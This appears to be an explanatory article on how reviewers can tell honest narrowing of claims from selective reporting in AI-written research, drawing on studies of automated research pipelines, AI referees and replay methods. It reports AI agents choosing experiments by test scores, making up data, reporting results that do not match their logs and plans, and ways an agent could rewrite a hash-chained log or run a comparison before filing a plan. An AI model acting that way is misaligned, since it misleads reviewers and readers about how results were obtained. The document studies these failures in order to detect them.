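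Of the 232 respondents who checked, 206 (89%) said they had mentioned discrepancies in their comments. That share is surprisingly high, because an earlier study by the same group found changed outcomes in only 31% of properly registered trials. Some respondents were probably describing what they would do if they found a discrepancy.

### Two pipelines that selected on test scores

AI research pipelines rarely have a public registration to look up. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for flaws in two open-source pipelines, Agent Laboratory and the more open-ended version of The AI Scientist. They gave both an invented task that no model could have seen in its training data. The task was to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

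The flaw most relevant to narrowed claims is using test scores to choose which experiment to report. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of a model, and a test set that they use once at the end. If a pipeline runs many versions and keeps the one with the best test score, that score will be too high, just as M's gain on its best group of datasets overstates its overall gain.

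Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects from each pipeline and took five experiments from each project. The five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and reran the pipeline's own selection step. A pipeline that did not use test scores would have made the same choices as before.

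| Experiment chosen (200 trials per condition) | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both pipelines clearly used the test scores, and The AI Scientist relied on them heavily. The experiment does not measure how much this inflates results in an ordinary run, where the version with the best validation score usually does well on the test set too.

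The other flaws were milder or less consistent. When The AI Scientist was shown the best published score for each benchmark, it chose 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without those scores. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either pipeline trained on test data or reported only the more flattering of two measures.

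Both pipelines sometimes used only part of the data or made up data, and the papers did not always mention it. In three runs, The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy on a task where deliberately wrong labels should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%. A reader who did not know about the wrong labels would have had no reason to doubt the number.

### What the classifier could detect

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could detect these flaws. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to say which projects had it. The model saw either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. For selection on test scores, the results were:

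| What the model saw | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 32% | 25% | 53.5% |
| Paper, logs and code | 67% | 27% | 70.0% |

The model judged 107 of the 200 papers (53.5%) correctly from the text. Random guessing would average 50%, and would do at least as well as the model about 18% of the time.

A flag based on the paper alone therefore means very little. It should raise a reader's estimate that a project is flawed from 50% to 56%, while a flag based on the logs and code should raise it to 71%. Flawed projects may be less common in practice. If one project in ten were flawed, only 12% of those flagged from the paper would be flawed, compared with 22% of those flagged with the help of the logs and code. The logs and code help a lot, but most flags would still be wrong at that rate, and the model would miss a third of the flawed projects.

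The paper often lacks the information that the model needs. The model was told to check whether the test score was well above the training and validation scores, and whether the authors had reported only the best of several runs. The second check requires the logs, which record the extra runs. The first should be possible from the text, but in the 20 runs that tested for training on test data, The AI Scientist reported test scores without training or validation scores to compare them with.

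The printed instructions for this flaw also end with a question about whether the paper involves "data leakage", a different flaw. This looks like a copying error. If the model received that version, both accuracy figures may be too low.

Both pipelines and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that judged them, date from the first half of 2025, and current models are far more capable. A newer model might pick up clues that Gemini missed, but no reader can find what the text leaves out, such as when M's author first thought of small datasets.

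### The same objection to hidden and disclosed weaknesses

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. For twelve weeks, 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, shared them on a server and reviewed each other's work. One laboratory founded a journal with AI referees that saw only the text. Given 16 flawed drafts, the referees caught the flaw in 11, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the weakness.

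Referees raised the objection to 69% of the broken drafts and 63% of the corrected ones, a difference of one paper. An editor who treated the objection as a sign of a broken draft would have been right about 17 of the 32 drafts, or 53%, almost the same accuracy as Luo and colleagues' classifier. Sixteen drafts of each kind is a small sample, so the true difference could be as large as 40 percentage points. The referees were not necessarily wrong to object, because a disclosed weakness can still be serious, but an editor can't tell from the objection whether the author had hidden the weakness.

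The referees were better at identifying what to test. A guest editor turned 276 of their criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Testing the criticisms that the referees had called major overturned the study's headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), compared with 24 of 120 (20%) for minor ones. A text-only review can therefore be a useful list of things to test.

Reading the code could settle such questions quickly. When the referees were unavailable, the journal's AI editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. In one, a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

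Without a referee, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory issued a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publishing. A reader of only the final versions would see a narrower claim and might suspect selection, even though the author had narrowed it publicly and for a good reason.

The study also suggests that text-only judges can mistake careful wording for careful claims. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar human preprints and scored the agents' studies about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, for how well the claims matched the evidence. Yet of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Human preprints may do this even more often, so the findings don't contradict each other. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured replication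 programme. All 21 text-only judging set-ups the researchers tried also failed a basic check using text with its words scrambled.

### Scores with and without the files

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 117 computer-science papers in a set-up called ResearchArena. An AI reviewer from Stanford scored the papers from the manuscripts alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and the researchers compared each paper with its files by hand.

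| Agent | Score from manuscript (of 10) | Score with files (of 10) | Papers that did not match their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

Different reviewers with different instructions produced the two sets of scores, so access to the files isn't the only reason the scores dropped. The change in the gaps between agents is more informative. Claude Code led Codex by half a point when the reviewer saw only the text, and by less than a tenth of a point when reviewers could open the files. Codex's papers best matched their records, and the text-only reviewer gave them little credit for this.

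In 28 of the 117 projects, the agent departed from its own plan when running experiments, for example by skipping a comparison it had promised. The text-only reviewer could not check for this because the plan was in the project files.

The Stanford reviewer also did poorly on human papers. Its average score was 5.59 for 100 papers that a leading conference had accepted and 5.34 for 100 that it had rejected, a gap too small to help much in telling the two groups apart. The conference's own reviewers had scored the groups 1.52 points apart, but their gap was bound to be larger because their scores had helped decide which papers were accepted.

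### When the flaw is in the text

Models also miss flaws that are fully described in the text, so better access would not fix everything. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and used a language model to add one flaw to each, such as more tuning for one method than for its rival. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. Other models then had to choose the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs.

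Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. A reviewer normally gets one design, with no sound copy to compare it with. Opus 5 did worse when it scored designs one at a time, giving the original the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had removed the pairs that several models found easy, so models may do better on ordinary flaws, but real papers often have several flaws at once.

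Some models preferred a flawed design because its flaw was disclosed more openly. One recognised that a design used leaked information, but favoured it because the leak was "explicitly disclosed". The referees in Maier's account made nearly the opposite mistake and kept largely the same objections despite the disclosure. Neither the models nor the referees worked out what the disclosed weakness meant for the claim.

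Models did better when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one of the two designs was flawed, and better still when told the type of flaw. This is a reason to give reviewers specific things to look for.

### Signs of a claim chosen after the results

Several features of a paper can suggest that the author chose a claim's scope to fit the favourable results, but all of them can also appear in honest papers.

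| Sign in the paper on M | Why it is suspicious | How an honest paper could show it |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" means fewer than 5,000 examples, and the author gives no reason | The author could have moved the cut-off to include the wins, which is why ICEMAN asks about arbitrary cut-offs | The cut-off is standard in the field and the author did not think to explain it |
| The paper has no results for larger datasets | In US survey experiments, the effects that authors left out were about half as large as those they reported | The author planned to study only small datasets |
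| The title promises better training "from scarce data", but the methods cover datasets of all sizes | Psychologists often add or change hypotheses after preregistering a study | The author narrowed the title to fit the evidence and reports all 20 results |
| The author does not say how many groupings or analyses they tried | Four ordinary choices can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 61% | The author tried only one and saw no need to say so |

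The evidence in the middle column shows that these practices exist or do harm, but it does not show that the signs identify the papers where the practices occurred. Nobody seems to have measured that. A sign is useful only if it is more common in papers with selection than in papers without selection.

A missing count is probably the weakest sign by this standard, because so many papers leave the count out. Suppose that 90% of papers with selection omit it, and so do 80% of papers without. A reader who began with a 50% suspicion of selection would raise it only to 53% if the count were missing, but would lower it to 33% if the count were stated, so a stated count is more informative than a missing one. A false count would mislead the reader, who could not detect it from the text alone.

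A narrow title can be a good sign. In ResearchArena, Codex often presented its work as a pilot or feasibility study, and its papers matched their files far more often than the other agents' did. Many of those studies were too small to support much, but Codex told readers so.

Missing results are the easiest to follow up. If the methods section lists 20 datasets and the results cover five, the reviewer can ask for the other 15. But if the methods section mentions only those five, the reviewer can't tell from the text that any are missing. For example, the short report on the Beatles song did not mention the third song.

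Each sign is harder to explain innocently when the others are also present. An unexplained cut-off matters less if the author plots M's gain against dataset size for all 20 datasets, because readers can then see how the result changes with other cut-offs. It matters more if the paper also leaves out the larger datasets. Even then, a reviewer has grounds to question the author but not to accuse them. An honest author can easily explain why the cut-off is 5,000 and what happened above it.

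A reviewer can find and correct an overstatement from the text alone when the paper's conclusion goes beyond its printed results. For example, the abstract may state that M "has no effect on accuracy" when the results give a non-significant difference with a wide confidence interval. Another example is a claim of success in a subgroup, made without an interaction test.

### What candour costs the author

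Suppose M's author found the pattern by searching and is deciding whether to write "we noticed this after seeing the scores". A text-only reviewer will probably not notice if the sentence is left out, just as Luo and colleagues' classifier missed most of the hidden selection, but every reviewer who reads the sentence can object. When reviewers treat a disclosed weakness as harshly as a hidden one, disclosing it leaves the author worse off.

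Admitting a flaw does authors less harm when reviewers can find it on their own. Maier's referees objected to most of the broken drafts, so the drafts' authors had little to lose by admitting the problem, but they also gained almost nothing.

Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and reward the admission itself. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their AI reviewers gave papers credit for being honest about negative results where human reviewers would not, whether or not the AI reviewers had the files. With such a reviewer, an author can raise a paper's score by admitting more weaknesses, without running the experiment that would settle the question.

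Journals and conferences can change what they reward. *FARS* (2026) describes a review of AI-written papers in which a short paper could score highly if it had "a clear, bounded central claim" that the evidence supported. A narrow claim therefore did not in itself count against a paper. The 88 human reviewers could also open the code, logs and raw results. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a study of whether code reproduces published results, in which the auditors did not count a mismatch as a new problem if the authors had already disclosed it.

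The agents in Maier's account seem to have responded when negative results began to earn the same credit as positive ones. Other agents cited negative results as often as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. No comparison group kept the old rewards, so the new rule may not fully explain these results.

A reviewer who sees only the paper could give separate marks for whether the claim fits the evidence and for how much the claim matters. An author who admits to searching would then get full marks for accuracy and lose some for importance. But an author who hid the search would usually get full marks for accuracy too, so admitting it benefits authors only if reviewers also catch some of those who hide it. In Luo and colleagues' test, a model that saw the paper alone was only 7 percentage points more likely to flag a project with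 hidden selection than a sound one. With the logs and code, it was 40 points more likely.

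## Records and reruns that show how a claim was chosen

A reviewer who suspects selection can ask for a plan that the author filed beforehand, the pipeline's log, or a rerun of the agent. If these do not settle the question, someone can test the claim on new data. Luo and colleagues' classifier caught about twice as many flawed projects once it could read the logs and code. However, authors and agents can get around each of these tools, including logs.

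### Plans fixed in advance

The strictest kind of plan is a registered report. Authors send a journal their hypotheses and methods before they have any results, and the journal decides at that point whether to publish. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

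Ordinary papers could hardly reach 96% positive results without some selection. Even if every hypothesis were true, the share of positive results could not be higher than the studies' average power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the 44% in registered reports would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true. Some of the gap may arise because authors choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. Scheel and colleagues say that less publication bias and fewer false positives in registered reports plausibly explain part of it.

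If a journal had accepted a plan to compare M with the baseline on 20 datasets, it would publish the result of 11 wins and 9 losses. The author would not need a claim about the small datasets to get published, and readers would see any such claim next to the planned comparison.

In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton (2024) point out that researchers rarely follow a plan perfectly. They think a plan is still valuable if the researchers document what they changed, but warn that most deviations in psychology go unreported or are reported unsystematically.

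Daniel Lakens explains when researchers can legitimately change a preregistered plan in *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024). Possible reasons include missing information in the plan and a statistical assumption that turns out to be false. Lakens asks researchers to consider how each change affects the validity of the inference and the severity of the test, meaning how likely the test was to show that the claim was wrong if it was.

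Suppose M's author planned to use all 20 datasets and then found that one of them had scrambled labels. Dropping that dataset makes the conclusion more valid. If the author checked the labels of all 20 datasets by the same rule, the test stays about as severe as before. If the author checked only the nine datasets where M lost, exclusions could help M but never hurt it, so the test is less severe. A reader can judge this if the paper states the original plan, what changed, whether the author had seen the scores before making the change, and what the original analysis would have shown.

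A plan helps people evaluate how severe a test is, according to Lakens and colleagues and *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on the Error Statistics blog. It does not by itself make the test more severe. Each change the author makes after seeing the data, even for a good reason, makes severity harder to evaluate because nobody knows which other changes the author would have accepted.

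The date on a plan proves when the author filed it, but not what results the author had already seen. In a clinical trial, the data do not exist yet when the researchers file the plan. But M's 20 datasets may already be public, and a pipeline could run the whole comparison in secret, find the five wins, and then file a plan to test M on small datasets. The official run would come after the plan, and with the same random seeds it would reproduce the wins exactly. To catch this, a reader needs a record of what the pipeline did before it filed the plan.

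### What a pipeline can record

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, designed a record of this kind, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. When an agent proposes a hypothesis, it enters a statement of the hypothesis, along with something a test could observe and a prior belief, meaning the probability it gives the hypothesis before testing. It then attaches each result as evidence and states a new belief with a reason. Every hypothesis also has a status of proposed, under test, supported, refuted or dormant.

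The software lets a computed result change the belief only if the agent certifies that the set-up was adequate and the result is valid. It lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only if the belief is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if the belief is 0.2 or lower.

A narrowed claim gets its own entry in the registry, linked to the original claim. For M, the registry would list "M beats the baseline on all 20 datasets" as refuted and "M beats the baseline on small datasets" as a later refinement.

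In one of Takahara and Mizoguchi's runs, an agent tried to explain how atoms arrange themselves in a family of crystals, according to one fixed simulation model. It assigned a prior probability of 0.50 to an explanation based on a known electronic effect, and the evidence lowered this to 0.14. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. These two failures led the agent to look elsewhere for an exception that became part of its final rule, to which it assigned a probability of 0.96. A paper that stated only the final rule would omit both failed versions.

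A comparison agent with the same language model but no protocol spent 83% of its steps on tests and never recorded a change in belief. But the protocol cannot ensure that the tests are hard enough. No hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high priors only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested them severely.

This matters for narrowed claims because they start with higher priors, which averaged 0.70 for refinements and 0.35 for entirely new hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, moving from 0.35 to 0.80 takes evidence more than seven times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, while moving from 0.70 to 0.80 takes evidence only 1.7 times as likely. If the agent raised its prior because of M's five wins and then attached the same wins as evidence, it could mark the narrowed claim as supported without any new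 data.

The agent can also leave things out. In one run with an older model, GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of them. An agent could also look at M's scores before proposing, with a modest prior, that M helps on small datasets. The registry would still show a normal sequence of hypothesis, test and evidence, so a reviewer should compare the time of each entry with the times when the experiments ran.

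Editing the log is harder but possible. Each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous hash, so if an old entry is changed, the hashes no longer match. But the log is stored in the run's own folder, and an agent that could rewrite the whole file could also recompute every hash. Depositing the latest hash with a journal or another outsider during the run would expose any later change to the entries up to that point.

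### A prediction that failed by its own rules

*How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a claim whose history was public. On the AITRAP platform, AI agents work on six problem domains and post their contributions to a ledger that only allows additions. A "bridge" is a post that builds on a post from another domain. In October 2026, a participant noticed that five of the nine bridges so far had grown out of its own line of work, and predicted that this majority would last.

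At first the prediction was too vague to fail. Other agents filed three challenges, and the participant revised the criterion after each.

| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 October | No definition of a bridge or a line of work, and no date for a verdict |
| 2 | 19–20 October | A rule for which posts belong to the line of work |
| 3 | 20–21 October | A verdict at the first snapshot with at least 20 bridges, and automatic refutation if there was none by 25 November |
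| 4 | 21 October | All the rules in one place, a 50% threshold, and a check on the counting script |

On 25 October, 9 of 79 bridges (11.4%) came from the participant's line of work. The participant declared the prediction refuted and gave up the stake on it.

Before counting, the script had to label the nine original bridges correctly. The first version failed because it compared a shortened identifier with full-length ones. Without this check, it would have reported an incorrect count of 0 of 79, although the conclusion would have been the same.

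AITRAP had changed its rewards on 21 October, and the number of bridges then grew quickly. The participant could also have easily narrowed the claim by saying that the prediction held under the old rewards. Lei and Lei mention the change only as a possible explanation and keep it out of the verdict. They recommend that future claims state in advance which reward rules they cover, so that the scope doesn't depend on the result.

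Readers can confirm from the ledger that the final criterion was in place 3.4 days before the snapshot. But some data already existed by then, and the participant had settled some definitions after seeing part of it, so Lei and Lei do not call the criterion preregistered in the strict sense. Their case covers a single claim, and one of them belongs to the AITRAP project, so it does not show how often agents would refute themselves in this way.

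### Running the agent again

Even a complete log leaves out what the agent would have claimed from other data. Nobody can rerun a human researcher with their memory erased, but Gunsilius and colleagues do the equivalent with AI agents. Their method, selective replay, has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one analysis with a p-value, *p*.
2. The researchers draw random subsamples of the data and run the agent's finished code on each. They call a subsample favourable if the analysis gives a p-value of *p* or lower.
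3. They give each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, and record whether it chooses the same analysis.
4. They calculate how much more often the copies choose that analysis on favourable data than on data in general.

This ratio is the number by which to multiply the p-value. Let *P* be the p-value that the analysis would give on a random dataset with no real effect, and let *A* be the event that the agent chooses the analysis. If someone had fixed the analysis in advance, Pr(*P* ≤ *p*) would simply be *p*. But readers see the analysis only when the agent has chosen it, so they need Pr(*P* ≤ *p* | *A*). Bayes' rule gives

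Pr(*P* ≤ *p* | *A*) = Pr(*P* ≤ *p*) × Pr(*A* | *P* ≤ *p*) / Pr(*A*) = *p* × λ,

where λ = Pr(*A* | *P* ≤ *p*) / Pr(*A*) is the ratio from the last step.

For example, suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. Among 10,000 datasets with no real effect, about 300 would give a p-value that low. If the agent chooses this analysis on 10% of all the datasets but on 20% of those 300, λ is 2. It then reports the analysis 1,000 times, and 60 of those reports have a p-value of 0.03 or lower. The correct p-value is therefore 0.06, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

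The formula reproduces the results in the paper. In the study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.0123. Copies of the model chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). If there were no real effect, 1.23% of datasets would be favourable, so copies would choose that analysis about 6.5% of the time overall. The rate on favourable subsamples is 2.42 times the overall rate, and multiplying the reported p-value by this ratio gives 0.030, which is still significant. In the minimum-wage study, the ratio for the same model was 1.72, which raised the p-value from 0.0252 to 0.0433. Because the number of reruns was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so Gunsilius and colleagues no longer count that result as significant.

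The immigration run also shows why an agent's notes are not enough. The agent tried the same analysis on six survey questions and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate". It described the extra analyses in its log as a "breadth check". A reviewer might have accepted that explanation, but the reruns showed that the choice depended on the result.

### How well the correction works

The four agents had false-positive rates from 54% to 98% in the simulated trials with no real effects. GPT-6-Luna had the highest rate, and Gunsilius and colleagues tested selective replay mainly on that model. They also used data from three published studies, where they either shuffled the treatment among participants or invented a treatment that nobody had received. In other simulations, they added a real effect on employment.

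| Data | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant after selective replay | Significant with a test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | – |
| Real studies, fake treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | – |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction reduced false positives to about the expected 5%, but the corrected test missed half of the smaller real effects. A test fixed in advance would have missed about a fifth, so planning the test is still better if the author knows beforehand what to test.

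In the simulated trials with no effect, copies chose the original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. The typical ratio was 19, which would raise a p-value of 0.01 to 0.19.

The agents' own corrections counted only the tests they happened to run, and varied widely. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent 200 times with shuffled treatments, its count varied from 12 to 1,252. A correction that depends so much on the run can't guarantee any error rate. It can also be far too strict, since selective replay gave the same finding a p-value of 0.053.

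The agents also rarely reported corrected p-values prominently. In the trials with no effects, three of the agents corrected nearly all their significant findings and GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. But no agent gave a corrected p-value as its headline result, and the corrected value appeared in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent.

### When a rerun misleads

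Selective replay relies on the prompt having stayed the same throughout. If M's author saw the scores and then told the agent to "look at the small datasets", the author made the selection, and the agent would look consistent in reruns with that prompt.

The method also assumes that an agent chooses much the same way on a subsample as on the full data. Subsamples are noisier, so a pattern that influenced the agent's choice in the full data may not show up in them. The correction will then be too small, and more reruns will not fix it. The agent must also describe its analysis truthfully so that the researchers can tell whether two copies made the same choice.

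Agents may also recognise well-known data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the original minimum-wage study in 18.7% of its reruns, and its ratio was almost exactly 1. Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data and got a ratio of 1.01, so recognition probably did not explain the first ratio. The agent had refused to lead with its most significant result, although it had looked at about 30 results.

If an agent's choices vary a lot, there may be nothing to measure. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, no copy of the agent chose the original analysis. The minimum-wage study took 3,000 reruns, which would cost about $5,000 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid. That is cheap compared with a clinical trial but expensive for a volunteer reviewer. The reruns are also possible only while the same model is still available.

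### Tests that nobody could have tried first

Researchers who use a language model to label data can try different prompts on a released model until the labels support the claim they want, and then preregister the prompt that worked. To prevent this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that they preregister the whole procedure, including rules for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't secretly try it on that model first, because the model hasn't been released when they preregister.

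They tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two claims that were false by construction. One was that AI had written some of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. The other was that people ate less on the second of two consecutive days, tested on 100 pairs of food diaries where this was true about half the time. When a combination supported the false claim on one model, it failed to support it on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a preregistered run with a new model, 6 of 7 failed to carry over.

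The carry-over rate of 27% is close to chance, so these figures don't mean that the next model resists manipulation. A combination counted as supporting the diary claim if the model picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs, and random guessing would reach that about 31% of the time. The protocol still succeeded, because the researcher's search gained nothing, but a 27% rate of false findings is too high. Thomas and colleagues note that a threshold of 59% would match the usual 5% significance level.

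The median wait for a new model was about 10 days. A researcher could still file many plans in private and publish only the one that worked. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a delay. M's author could use the same approach by committing to the next five small datasets that other people release.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to look for ways a claim could fail before it is published. Each paper would include the agent's best attempt to refute its own conclusion, and reviewers could send in an agent of their own. Such attempts used to take researchers a lot of time, but an agent that can produce an analysis with little effort can also challenge it without much more. Maier's account suggests this can work, since tests of the referees' major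 criticisms overturned about half of the headline conclusions.

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey to show how easily agents find what they look for. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no link. Both succeeded. The first found that depression scores were 0.0045 points lower for each extra unit of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second found a change of +0.0005 (p = 0.855).

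The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent failed to establish a link, but its 95% confidence interval (−0.0050 to 0.0060) includes the first agent's estimate. Its result therefore does not rule out the link that the first agent found.

This example also shows a weakness in the proposal, since an agent told to break a claim can search for a null result just as another agent can search for a positive one. Its attempt also needs a plan that states beforehand which result would count against the claim. Fa and Culjak add that further analysis of the same data can't replace a new experiment.

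### A procedure for the paper on M

Suppose a reviewer receives the paper on M, with the claim that "M beats the baseline on small datasets", and can ask for the pipeline's files. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work.

| Check | Points to honest scoping | Points to selection |
|---|---|---|
| Read the plan and its date | It names small datasets and the cut-off of 5,000 examples | It names all 20 datasets, and the paper doesn't mention the change |
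| Look for runs before the plan | Short tests that the code works, without accuracy scores | A full comparison on the same datasets |
| Trace the claim through the log | The agent derived it from M's design before the scores came in | The agent tried groups by size, number of classes and label noise, and kept the one that worked |
| Ask why any datasets are missing | The same rule applied to both methods, whoever won | The author looked for faults only where M lost |
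| Rerun the agent on altered scores | It makes claims about small datasets whatever the scores are | It finds a different favourable group each time |

If the author already says in the paper that they noticed the pattern after seeing the scores, signs of selection in the log only confirm this. The reviewer should then ask the author to present the claim as exploratory and list the other groupings, but has no reason to accuse anyone of hiding something.

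Selective replay would not work well here, because a subsample of 20 datasets would contain only one or two small ones. The reviewer can instead rerun the agent with its original prompt on scores whose "M" and "baseline" labels have been randomly swapped. If the agent always reports on the small datasets, M should win all five by luck in about 6 of 200 reruns. If the agent reports whichever of four separate groups of five looks best, M should win all five in that group in about 24. An agent that considers more groupings will find such a group even more often.

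This comparison also shows how much to trust the five wins. If the agent reports a group at least as impressive as the original in 60 of 200 reruns, chance would produce such a claim about 30% of the time, regardless of the p-value in the paper.

Finally, the reviewer can ask for results on five new small datasets and five new large ones. These results test whether the claim is true, not how the author chose it. If M wins on all the new small datasets and loses on most of the large ones, the reviewer can accept the claim however the author arrived at it. If M wins on only two or three of the small ones, the author should remove the claim that M beats the baseline on small datasets from the abstract, even if they planned it from the start.
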